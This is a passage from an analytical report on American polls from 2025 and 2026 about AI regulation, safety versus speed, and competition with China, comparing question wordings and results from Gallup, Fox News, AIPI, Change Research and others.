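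TIPP did not ask respondents to choose between safety and another goal. People who want the government to spend more on AI may also want strict rules for the companies that build it, so the 54% does not show a preference for competition over safety.

Two weeks later the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards on AI. The survey ran from 13 to 15 February with a margin of error of 2 points. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) prints a question that began by telling voters that China's latest models were now on par with American ones. Voters then chose the statement closest to their view:

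- 47% said that China's advances threaten national security and make Americans less safe.
- 30% said that China could overtake the American economy, hurting businesses and eliminating jobs.
- 23% said they were not concerned.

The question mentioned China but no drawback of safety rules, and it had no "not sure" option. Another question in the survey, about the threat to national security, included a "no opinion" option. On that question, 46% were very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned, 12% slightly concerned and 7% not at all concerned. When voters were told that China relies on American-designed chips for its AI models, 40% strongly agreed and 33% somewhat agreed that the United States should restrict chip sales to China. More voters were optimistic (47%) than concerned (34%) about America's ability to compete globally in technology.

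Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 57% of the same voters had never heard of DeepSeek. Another 26% had heard of it but knew little about it, and 17% called themselves familiar or somewhat familiar with it. By comparison, 19% had never heard of ChatGPT. Since 77% saw a threat to security or the economy, at least a third of the voters surveyed must have seen a threat without having heard of DeepSeek before. They were responding to what the question had just told them, or to older worries about China.

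The DeepSeek episode was unlikely to change opinion on AI rules quickly, because so few people knew about it. If a quarter of the 17% who knew something about it had switched from the safety-first answer to the competition-first answer, the safety-first share among all voters would have fallen by about 4 points, too little for most of these polls to detect. Politicians and journalists may have changed the minds of people who never learned the company's name, but that would have taken longer.

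### Support for regulation in the same weeks

Several pollsters asked about regulation in general at about this time, without mentioning China or any drawback of rules. Ipsos interviewed about 1,080 adults on 28 and 29 January, a day or two after shares fell, and repeated a question from April 2023 about how large a role the government should have in overseeing AI. The share who wanted a major role rose from 38% to 43%, and the share who wanted no role rose from 13% to 15% (Ipsos, 2025). If both samples were about the same size, the margin of error for the change is a little over 4 points even before allowing for weighting, so the 5-point rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. A sizeable fall in support would have been visible. Ipsos kept the wording the same, which makes the two polls easier to compare, but they were almost two years apart, and much else happened in AI between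 them, including most of the growth of ChatGPT.

| Poll | More regulation | No change | Less regulation | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute, 6–10 February, 1,170 likely voters | 57% | 15% | 7% | 21% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 13–15 February, 2,076 registered voters | 58% | Not offered | 24% | 18% |
| YouGov, 5–7 March, 1,132 adult citizens | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |

The figures for Americans for Responsible Innovation come from a narrower Morning Consult question, which asked whether voters worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough. The question had no middle option, which probably explains why so many more people sided with less regulation than in the other polls. Even so, the answers in the table all lean toward more regulation. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 41% of adults wanted AI to be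 much more regulated, more than eight times the share who wanted any reduction.

The poll by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, is the most useful of the three because the same people also rated the importance of American leadership in AI. The *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) reports that 45% thought it very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 28% somewhat important. The question didn't name China. Since 73% called leadership important and 57% wanted more regulation, at least 30% of the voters must have given both answers. Those people either saw no conflict between the two goals or did not think about one, since no question raised the possibility.

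Cicero also asked whether it should be easier or harder for companies to develop AI for four purposes. For AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, 50% of voters said easier and 10% said harder. For AI that makes groceries cheaper, 45% said easier. AI that improves national security had the weakest result, with 34% saying easier and 17% harder. Voters who want more regulation in general may therefore want less of it where they can picture a benefit. But if DeepSeek had convinced them that the country was in a technological emergency, national security would probably have done better than cheaper groceries.

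### Change Research in March

Change Research's survey of 2,299 registered voters, conducted from 23 to 28 March 2025, is the first poll after R1 described here in which choosing safety meant giving something up. Change Research recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and text messages to people on the voter file, then weighted the sample by traits including age, education and 2024 vote. The respondents were neither a standing opt-in panel nor a probability sample. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points is a modeled figure.

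The questionnaire, Change Research (2025), gives the two positions:

- The government should regulate AI strictly to keep it safe and fair, even at the cost of slower innovation and American companies that are "less competitive globally".
- The government should have fewer rules so that the United States can innovate quickly and compete globally, "even if it increases AI risks".

Voters chose strict rules by 62% to 20%, with about 18% not sure. Among those who chose a side, 76% did so. Change Research reported that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans preferred strict rules.

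Voters saw both drawbacks in a single sentence, although the firm's 2025 article mentions only slower innovation and Swartz mentions only the loss of competitiveness. The 62% is more impressive than the 2025 article suggests, because many people would hardly notice slower innovation, but less competitive American companies might mean fewer jobs.

The question does not mention China, but voters probably had it in mind. The question immediately before told them that the government had policies to slow China's development of AI and asked their opinion of those policies. 65% supported the goal of protecting America's lead, including 80% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats. In the next question, 62% of the same sample chose strict rules even if they reduced competitiveness, so at least 27% of voters must have given both answers.

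The Change Research poll asked its questions in a similar order to the America's New Majority Project survey of May 2024, where support for limits on AI dropped to 50% after a set of questions about China. Support held up much better in the Change Research poll, and the difference may lie in what voters read about China. McLaughlin & Associates, which ran the 2024 interviews, had warned respondents that slowing down at home could let China take the world lead. Change Research described a policy of slowing China down, which might have reassured voters that the government was dealing with the problem. Change Research did not measure support before the China question, so nobody can tell how much higher it would have been without that question.

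The nearest earlier question from the same firm is the one it asked for the Tech Oversight Project in spring 2023.

| Change Research question | Safety-first | Competition-first | Not sure | Lead | Share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2023, for the Tech Oversight Project | 54% | 15% | 31% | 39 points | 78% |
| March 2025 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 42 points | 76% |

More people had an opinion in 2025 than in 2023, but they divided in almost the same proportions. The 2025 question was also a harder test of support for strict rules, because voters who chose them had to accept a loss of competitiveness, which in 2023 was only the opponents' claim. If DeepSeek had badly damaged support for AI rules, the 2025 poll should have shown it, since it came two months after the fall in shares and asked about competing with the rest of the world. The two wordings differ, so the comparison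 can't rule out a smaller effect. A harder question would normally lower the safety-first share, but some other change could have raised it by the same amount.

An even larger share chose safety that spring when the question described a milder downside. Gallup mentioned only slower development, and 80% of respondents favored keeping safety rules, while 9% favored speed.

### AIPI's questions again in June 2026

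The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) repeated its three January 2025 pairings in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) also includes a version of a fourth January question, on whether AI policy should prioritize keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or giving developers the freedom to innovate. That question does not name China.

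| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 | Rise in the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% not sure | 78% to 8%, 14% not sure | 5 points |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% not sure | 63% to 17%, 19% not sure | 15 points |
| Safety mandates or a ban | 58% to 20%, 22% not sure | 66% to 21%, 13% not sure | 8 points |
| Keeping AI from enemies or freedom to innovate | 52% to 27%, 21% not sure | 71% to 17%, 12% not sure | 19 points |

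The margin of error for a change between the two polls is √(3.5² + 4.2²), or about 5.5 points. The rise from 73% to 78% is within that margin and could be chance, but the rise from 48% to 63% is too large to be chance. Pollsters calculate their margins for a result of 50%, however, and the margin shrinks for larger majorities. Near 75% the combined margin is about 4.7 points, so the 5-point rise is borderline. The 8-point rise for mandates over a ban is also outside the margin, though by less than the rise for a ban over no regulation.

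In the first three rows, support for the less popular answer hardly changed. "No regulation" went from 7% to 8% against mandates and from 18% to 17% against a ban. The more popular answers grew almost entirely because fewer people were unsure. Among people who chose a side, 91% preferred mandates to no regulation in both years. The share who preferred a ban to no regulation rose from 73% to 79%, which is much less than the rise from 48% to 63% among all respondents and barely more than chance could explain.

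Two changes in the AI Policy Institute's method could have reduced the "not sure" share without anyone changing their mind. The 2026 sample was made up of likely voters, who follow politics more closely than the general public and tend to have more opinions. The institute also gave less weight in 2026 to people who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who are not reading properly. The 2025 toplines mention no such adjustment. Careless respondents may well pick "not sure" more often, and if they do, giving them less weight would raise the shares of both other answers.

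The options changed as well. In 2025, the safety mandates required companies to get a government oversight board's approval before releasing a model. In 2026, AIPI dropped the board, called the option "regulatory guardrails" and replaced cyberattacks, one of the two examples of extreme risks, with AI evading human control. A policy without an approval board is milder and probably easier to support. The question about enemies changed even more, because the first option now included "maintaining America's strategic advantage". A voter who cares mostly about winning the race could pick it for that reason alone. In a poll of 1,023 likely voters a week later, about two-thirds put keeping AI from adversaries above accelerating innovation, while 21% put innovation first, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

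Of the four questions, AIPI changed the wording least on the choice between a ban and no regulation, replacing systems "larger" than existing ones with "more powerful" ones and making only small changes elsewhere. The parties also moved furthest apart on this question. Support for a ban rose from 47% to 73% among Democrats but only from 48% to 56% among Republicans, and with about 340 Republicans in the 2026 sample, their rise could be chance. The January 2025 interviews took place as Trump was returning to office. By June 2026, Democrats had watched his administration oppose AI regulation for well over a year, and "no regulation" may have sounded to them like its policy. That would explain, without any effect from DeepSeek, why they moved so much more than Republicans.

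The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the majorities for regulation shrank after January 2025, and some evidence that support for a temporary ban grew. It cannot isolate DeepSeek's effect, because the two polls were seventeen months apart and none of the first three questions mentions China, so voters who had become more worried about losing the race were not prompted to consider that.

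### No repeated question about China

The obvious test of DeepSeek's effect on opinion would be a forced-choice question that names China, asked in identical words before and after January 2025, but no pollster appears to have published one. In May 2024, America's New Majority Project asked whether rapid American development or Chinese leadership was the greater risk, and Public First asked a question in which responsible development lost. In an AIPI poll reported by TIME, 50% preferred stopping every country from building a powerful system to outpacing China. None of these three questions has a published repeat. AIPI's question on how to keep a lead over China is also missing from its June 2026 toplines.

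The closest thing to a series of polls on China is about exports, and respondents weren't asked to choose between safety and speed. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, 63% supported banning exports of powerful models to potential adversaries, compared with 64% in the earlier May poll. Both polls were taken before DeepSeek was widely known. In the June 2026 survey, where the question was worded differently, 64% favored limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries.

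Pollsters, including RMG Research in March 2026, later asked people to choose between regulation and a Chinese lead, but they had no earlier answers for comparison. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which contains RMG's question, also tracks a more general one, whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 35% to 34% in June 2023 and by 48% to 28% in July 2025, six months after R1, but the two were tied at 39% in March 2026. Opinion of AI can evidently shift that much for reasons unrelated to China, so even asking a China question once in 2024 and once in 2026 would not have isolated DeepSeek's effect. Pollsters would have had to ask it in December 2024 and again in February 2025.

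## April to December 2025: Gallup, university and Fox News polls

From 25 April to 5 May 2025, a month after Change Research found that 62% of voters favored strict rules even if they made the US somewhat less competitive, Gallup asked adults a similar question with a milder trade-off. A much larger majority favored rules.

### Gallup's forced choice

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked a nationally representative sample of adults to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if this means slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this means reducing those rules.

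Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose to maintain the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 90% wanted to maintain the rules. So did 88% of all Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

The only drawback given in the question was slower development, and China was not mentioned. A respondent who took slower development to mean waiting a few extra months for a better chatbot had little to give up.

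The rest of the wording probably also raised support for the safety-first answer. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, although the federal government had few rules written specifically for AI. Choosing speed therefore meant giving up protections that respondents may have believed they already had. The mention of data security broadened the appeal of the rules, since people with no opinion about dangerous AI may still worry about theft of their medical records.

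Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 80% does not show support for any particular law. It found that 97% agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% thought the government should write rules for private companies. Another question option, a shared set of rules written by companies together, had 53% support, and 16% would let each company write its own. On testing before release, 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently pick more than one answer. The government approval that Sacks calls an "FDA for AI" is thus much less popular than rules in general.

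Of the 9% who favored speed, 56% trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who favored keeping the rules. Some who chose speed may have done so because they saw little danger in AI, whatever they thought about foreign competition.

### What the same respondents said about competition

In the same survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the rules, at least 59% must have both wanted the rules and thought a US lead was important. Only 12% thought the country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind, and 32% were unsure.

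Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% were opposed. Gallup did not ask a similar question about whether people would still keep AI safety rules if a rival pulled ahead as a result.

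That is a 30-point swing in the margin between the two sides, the same size as the fall in the lead for limits on AI in the May 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project. The match is partly luck, because the subjects differ. An enemy's autonomous weapons are a more direct threat than a better Chinese chatbot, so the weapons question probably overstates how much mentioning a rival would reduce support for safety rules. But the swing shows that the people who gave the 80% answer were not indifferent to rivals, which Gallup hadn't mentioned in that question.

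Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's overview of the results, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figure for the choice between safety rules and speed. It reports that 68% of adults call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, that trust in AI is still low and largely unchanged, and that optimism about its effect on jobs and the economy has declined. Since people who trusted AI less were more likely to favor rules in 2025, nothing in these trends suggests that support for rules has collapsed, though measuring current support would require asking the question again.

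### RAND's ratings of American leadership

RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans from its American Life Panel in the same spring and drew what seems to be the opposite conclusion. It asked them to rate how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two percent gave a rating of 6 or more, including 37% who gave a 10. Another 13% chose 5, and about 15% chose a lower rating. RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, and the answers were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10.

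RAND takes these figures as a resounding yes on whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win, and says people appear to agree that winning should be a top national priority. But these are importance ratings, so a person could give both leadership and safety a 10.

The RAND and Gallup results do not conflict. Gallup's respondents cared about leadership about as much as RAND's did and still chose the rules. Some may have thought that the United States could slow down a little and stay in front, others that good rules would help it lead, and others may have put safety first knowing that the country could lose its lead. Neither survey shows how many people held each view.

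After allowing for sex, education and age, RAND found that people more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the wish to lead has more to do with the promise of the technology, while worry about China comes from attitudes toward China in general. If so, a single Chinese product would not change that worry much, which fits the polls taken after DeepSeek released R1.

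A year later, in June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question, with answers in words instead of numbers. American leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too important or not at all important to 22%. The share who consider it important is therefore 43% or 77%, depending on whether "somewhat important" counts. Leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 and over but only 26% of those under 30. In the May 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, older voters had also been the quickest to abandon limits on AI after questions about China.

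Pew also asked which country was ahead. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Sacks and the companies base their arguments on an American lead of some months, but about a third of the public thinks China already leads. This complicates every question in which choosing safety "lets" China take the lead. People who think China is ahead may see little to lose by choosing safety, or they may see an emergency. Unless pollsters also ask who is ahead, they cannot tell which of these views respondents hold.

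### The University of Maryland's survey, step by step

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to find out what people would decide after considering the arguments, whereas most of these polls record immediate answers. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults for about 20 minutes each. They came from commercial opt-in panels, so the reported 3-point margin of error is only a rough guide.

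The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, in which it opposed regulation, saying it would keep the United States from dominating AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the survey as a response to that plan.

According to the full questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents first read a briefing on what AI programs do and their expected benefits, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumors and trillions of dollars of economic growth. They then read about harms, such as wrong information, biased decisions and fake videos. They also read that some experts fear humans could lose control of very capable programs, while others think such fears are exaggerated. The briefing also explained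 that a government can act after a product has hurt someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

Respondents then read a proposal for what the survey called pre-testing. The government, or an independent body that it verified, would test new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. Companies could not put a program that failed into general use. Respondents then rated how convincing they found each of ten arguments, which alternated between the two sides.

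| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | For | 83% | 39% |
| So much caution will hurt innovation, raise prices and forfeit benefits | Against | 60% | 20% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors, so caution is worth some lost innovation | For | 84% | 40% |
| Industry can develop tests and standards faster than the government | Against | 64% | 22% |
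| AI errors have already caused irreversible harm, such as false accusations of fraud | For | 84% | 47% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | Against | 62% | 20% |
| Companies have used AI against their own customers, such as by denying insurance claims | For | 82% | 45% |
| Companies will fix problems themselves to keep their customers | Against | 59% | 19% |
| Many AI programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | For | 77% | 33% |
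| Federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 25% |

After the arguments, respondents saw the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10. Seventy percent rated it above 5, 15% exactly 5 ("just tolerable"), and 15% below 5. When they then made their decision, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

The results suggest that many people support AI rules even when they know the drawbacks. Since 60% found the innovation argument convincing and 79% favored pre-testing, at least 39% must have found that argument convincing and still favored the tests. The gap between the arguments for and against pre-testing was also wider among people who found them very convincing than among all who found them convincing. No argument against pre-testing was very convincing to more than 25%, while four of the five arguments for it were very convincing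 to 39% or more.

More Republicans than Democrats found the innovation argument convincing (65% to 57%), but Republicans were also slightly more likely to favor pre-testing. Independents were the least supportive of pre-testing. They were also less likely to have read or heard much about AI and tended to find arguments on both sides less convincing, so their lower support may reflect a lack of interest more than opposition.

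The programme used the same approach for other proposals, except that respondents voted on audits of existing programs without new arguments. The first five proposals in the table were before Congress, and the sixth was an international treaty.

| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | All, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% | 81% |
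| Audit decision-making AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% | 77% |
| Make companies disclose training data to the government on request | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% | 84% |
| Negotiate a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% | 81% |

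Of the arguments against disclosure, 59% found it convincing that handing over data risks leaks, and 66% that officials should have to persuade a judge first. More respondents found the arguments for disclosure convincing, with 78% accepting that tests alone will miss problems and 80% that the government could not otherwise discover illegally collected data.

The arguments against the deepfake rules were the least convincing in the survey. Only 53% found it convincing that existing laws are enough to deal with deepfakes, and 57% that labels would restrict free expression. The arguments for the rules, that deepfakes ruin reputations and damage democracy, convinced 84% and 83%. On campaign advertisements, 53% found it convincing that defamation law is sufficient and 56% that deepfakes have good uses in politics. The supporting arguments, about divisive lies and the weakness of defamation law,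 each convinced 82%.

The last column allows a comparison with March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1, when the programme asked about the same proposals. Support for each of the five domestic proposals changed by at most 4 points, rising slightly for two. Support for the treaty fell by 7 points, which is probably more than chance would produce if the 2024 sample was of similar size. The treaty was the only proposal on which respondents read that other countries could gain an advantage. That argument, which 60% found convincing, was that AI weapons may be more accurate than soldiers and that countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty would get ahead of those that obeyed it. 64% accepted the argument that existing treaties already protect civilians. More respondents found the arguments about the danger of weapons outside human control (81%) and the limits of testing (74%)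 convincing. The fall since 2024 might reflect greater fear of rivals or news of drone warfare, which has little to do with AI regulation at home.

The survey is therefore weaker evidence about the Action Plan than the programme's press release implies. None of the ten arguments about pre-testing mentions China, or any country overtaking the United States. The arguments against pre-testing are about prices, innovation and bureaucracy. The programme attributes the innovation argument to two 2023 papers by the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that worked with Public First on the May 2024 poll in which the safety-first answer included a Chinese lead and lost. The programme says experts from each side checked that it had used the strongest arguments, but by the summer of 2025 the strongest argument in Washington against AI rules was about China.

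The proposals also differed from the rules in dispute. Making a bank wait for tests on its loan software would not directly cause the country to lose its lead over China. Under most of these proposals, the companies that build the most powerful models could have kept racing. People who favor testing a hiring program may feel differently about delaying the next frontier model, but they were not asked about that.

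### No regulation as the alternative

YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) reports a survey of 1,108 adult citizens, conducted from 25 to 27 August, that asked about regulation without mentioning China or any drawback of regulation. Half (50%) wanted much more regulation of AI, 21% wanted somewhat more, 8% no change, and 7% less, while 14% were not sure. The total of 71% for more regulation was the same as in YouGov's March survey, but the share who wanted much more had risen from 41%. YouGov asked each person about a random half of its 42 industries, so only about 550 people rated AI, and the margin of error for that question is closer to 6 points than the published 4.2. The rise is therefore near the limit of what chance could produce. A larger share wanted much more regulation of AI than of pornography (44%) or firearms (43%).

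The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, did include China in the argument against rules, and only 15% preferred no regulation in order to compete with China. That answer required rejecting regulation altogether, and 97% of Gallup's respondents had said that AI safety should be subject to rules, so the 15% presumably leaves out many people who badly want to beat China but would accept some regulation.

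TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, also reported a survey of 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. In it, 69% said a single national standard for AI is important so that start-ups can compete against bigger companies. Trump defends a single standard by warning that China will catch up, but TechNet's question gave voters a reason unrelated to China and no opposing argument.

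### Fox News in December

Of the 2025 polls, the one Fox News conducted from 12 to 15 December came closest to Trump's argument. Its pollsters interviewed 1,001 registered voters, 746 by telephone and 255 online. The margin of error was 3 points.

Fox News (2025) prints the exact question, which was what should be "the top priority for U.S. policy on artificial intelligence development". Voters chose between two answers, in varying order:

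- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" (80%)
- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (19%)

Fox News did not offer "not sure" as an answer, but 1% volunteered that they did not know. The Fox News and Gallup results differ more than their identical headline figures suggest.

| | Gallup, April–May 2025 | Fox News, December 2025 |
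|---|---|---|
| Sample | All adults | Registered voters |
| China named | No | Yes, as a reason for speed |
| Stated cost of safety | Slower development | None |
| Safety-first | 80% | 80% |
| Competition-first | 9% | 19% |
| Unsure | 11% (offered) | 1% (volunteered) |
| Lead | 71 points | 61 points |
| Share of those who chose | 90% | 81% |

The share of people choosing competition was twice as high in the Fox News poll as in Gallup's. Pressing undecided people to choose could explain the whole gap. If all of Gallup's unsure respondents had picked speed, its result would have been 80% to 20%, almost exactly what Fox News found. But undecided people rarely all choose the same side, so the mention of China probably also led some voters to choose competition. The polls also differ in population and method, and the totals alone aren't enough to work out how much each factor contributed.

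The question stated no downside to careful development, so voters could choose it and still expect the United States to stay ahead. The phrase "risks and effects within the United States" is also broad enough to cover lost jobs and rising inequality as well as dangerous systems. Two questions earlier, Fox News had asked whether AI would increase income inequality, so some of the 80% may have been thinking about wages. The poll is good evidence that a general appeal to beat China does not win a majority, but weak evidence of how voters would respond if China actually took the lead.

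Fox News reported that majorities of every group favored careful development, but women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 were more likely to do so than men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over. Pew also found an age difference, with older people putting far more weight on American leadership than younger people did.

Voters had also become more concerned about AI, with 63% extremely or very concerned in December 2025, up from 56% in May 2023, when Fox News asked half its sample the same question. The polls' margins of error were 3 and 4 points, so the margin for the change is 5 points and the rise is probably real.

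Voters mostly agreed on caution but were divided over who should enforce it. When Fox News asked whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% named the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while 11% said nobody should regulate it. Since 19% had put rapid advancement first, at least 7% of all voters wanted speed and also named a regulator, though some of them probably chose the industry itself.

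## January to August 2026: asking voters to accept a Chinese lead

The Fox News poll of December 2025 did not attach a downside to careful development. In the spring of 2026, three pollsters included the one that Trump, Cruz and Sacks warn about, that China may take the lead, or at least move faster, if the United States puts safety first. Public First had included a similar downside in May 2024, and the safety-first answer lost. The published results from 2026 range from a tie to a clear win for safety.

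### Stricter rules and the American lead

Change Research interviewed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz reports that a majority would rather have stricter rules for AI, even if this means potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it, even if it meant a Chinese lead. Swartz gives no percentages for these results, and the full data are in a Change Research portal that requires sign-up. "A majority" could mean just over half, or more than the 62% who chose strict rules in the firm's March 2025 survey.

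Judging by his wording, Republican support for the rules in 2026 was probably below 50%, with a sizeable group undecided. For 2025 he writes of majority support across party lines. For 2026 he claims a majority only for voters as a whole, and says only that Republican supporters outnumber opponents. If most Republicans had accepted the risk of a Chinese lead, he would have had every reason to say so, because it would have been his most striking finding.

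Between the two surveys, the stated downside of safety rules became more serious but less certain. In March 2025 it was slower innovation and less competitive American companies. In April 2026 it was the United States losing first place to a rival. The 2025 question described the loss of competitiveness as a certain result of the rules, but in 2026 Change Research wrote that the rules would only "potentially" cede the lead, so a voter could choose them and bet that China would not get ahead.

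Voters were already uneasy about AI. In a Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years; 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better. The April survey also found that opposition to building data centers had grown sharply since 2025, according to *Reports from the field*, Change Research's list of its publications. Someone who dislikes AI for its effect on jobs or electricity bills could choose stricter rules for that reason, whatever they think about China.

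Change Research works for Democratic campaigns, so readers have reason to check its record. In November 2026 the firm announced that it had tied for third among 32 national pollsters in an assessment of midterm accuracy by AtlasIntel, another polling firm. Accurate election forecasts suggest that a pollster's samples resemble the electorate, but they cannot show whether a question about a trade-off was fair, because there is no vote count to compare the answers with.

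On 9 and 10 March, RMG Research interviewed 1,000 registered voters online for Napolitan News Service. It asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. By Franklin's formula, the margin of error on that 10-point lead is about 5.4 points, so the lead is probably real. Among those who chose, 57% said limited regulation was the bigger risk.

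RMG asked about risks rather than preferences. A voter could consider strict regulation the greater risk and still want moderate rules, which RMG did not offer as an option. The question also described what could go wrong with strict regulation but not what could go wrong without it. That should have helped the competition-first answer, which still lost.

Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. If each party made up about a third of the sample, chance could produce a 6-point difference, so the figures don't show that Republicans were more cautious. But they also show no sign of the extra Republican resistance that Change Research found in April.

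America's New Majority Project also asked voters about the greater risk in May 2024, and more of them named a Chinese lead then. The two polls don't show that voters stopped fearing China in between, because the questions differed. The 2024 question came with a one-sided warning about China and compared a Chinese lead with rapid development. RMG's question compared it with companies that have few rules, and many people who like fast progress distrust technology companies.

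### Trump's own voters

Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports how people who voted for Trump in 2024 answered a similar question. One option was to make sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if that means China develops it faster. The other was to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that means fewer safeguards. Political Bytes (2026) describes an April poll on AI and cryptocurrency by Public First, which conducts Politico's polls, and the China question probably comes from that survey.

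Politico divides Trump's voters by whether they identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Among those who do not, 54% put safety first. MAGA voters are the most likely to trust Trump when he says that regulation would help China, but they split evenly, 42% to 42%.

In 2024, Public First had found that more adults chose speed than safety, so a tie among Trump's most loyal supporters in 2026 looks like a large shift toward safety. Most of the apparent shift may come from the wording. In 2026, choosing safety no longer meant letting China "take the lead", only that China would develop AI faster, and a country that moves faster may still be behind. People who wanted to beat China also had to accept fewer safeguards, a drawback the 2024 question didn't mention. Both changes would move people toward safety even if nobody's opinion had changed.

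| Poll | What choosing safety might cost | Safety-first | Competition-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, May 2024, adults | China takes the lead | 35% | 43% |
| RMG Research, March 2026, registered voters | China "might" become world leader | 43% | 33% |
| Change Research, April 2026, registered voters | "Potentially" ceding the lead to China | A majority | A minority |
| Politico, spring 2026, non-MAGA Trump voters | China develops AI faster | 54% | Under 46% |
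| Politico, spring 2026, MAGA Trump voters | China develops AI faster | 42% | 42% |

The safety-first answer lost only in the one question that presented the Chinese lead as certain. This pattern is tentative but worth testing, because there are few polls and they sampled different populations. A pollster could test it cheaply by telling half of a sample that China "might" take the lead and the other half that it would.

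Concern about jobs may explain part of the split among Trump's voters. Non-MAGA Trump voters were more likely than MAGA voters to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (51% to 42%). Some of them may have understood "safe and well-regulated" to include protection from layoffs, which has little to do with bioweapons or loss of control. MAGA voters were also more likely to say the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads the world on AI (55%, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Kamala Harris voters).

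Few Trump voters of either kind wanted no rules. Only 13% thought the federal government should stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted strict regulations or at least broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters are not persuaded that no regulation is best, but that "they don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

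### AIPI's questions in June 2026

The question AIPI gives most prominence, from its June survey of likely voters, did not mention China. Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Few voters want no regulation, and Politico found the same among Trump's voters.

In its June report, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) acknowledges the argument that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China". But none of its June questions about domestic rules gave that as a drawback. They listed red tape, slower innovation, government control and costs to companies instead. AIPI's toplines show that the results varied with the policy and the objection.

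| What voters chose or supported in June 2026 | Drawback or rival goal in the question | All voters | Lead | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | None | 78% to 8% | 70 points | 77% to 9% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% to 13% | 58 points | 72% to 14% |
| Focus on safety review rather than on AI opportunity | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% to 19% | 50 points | 62% to 23% |
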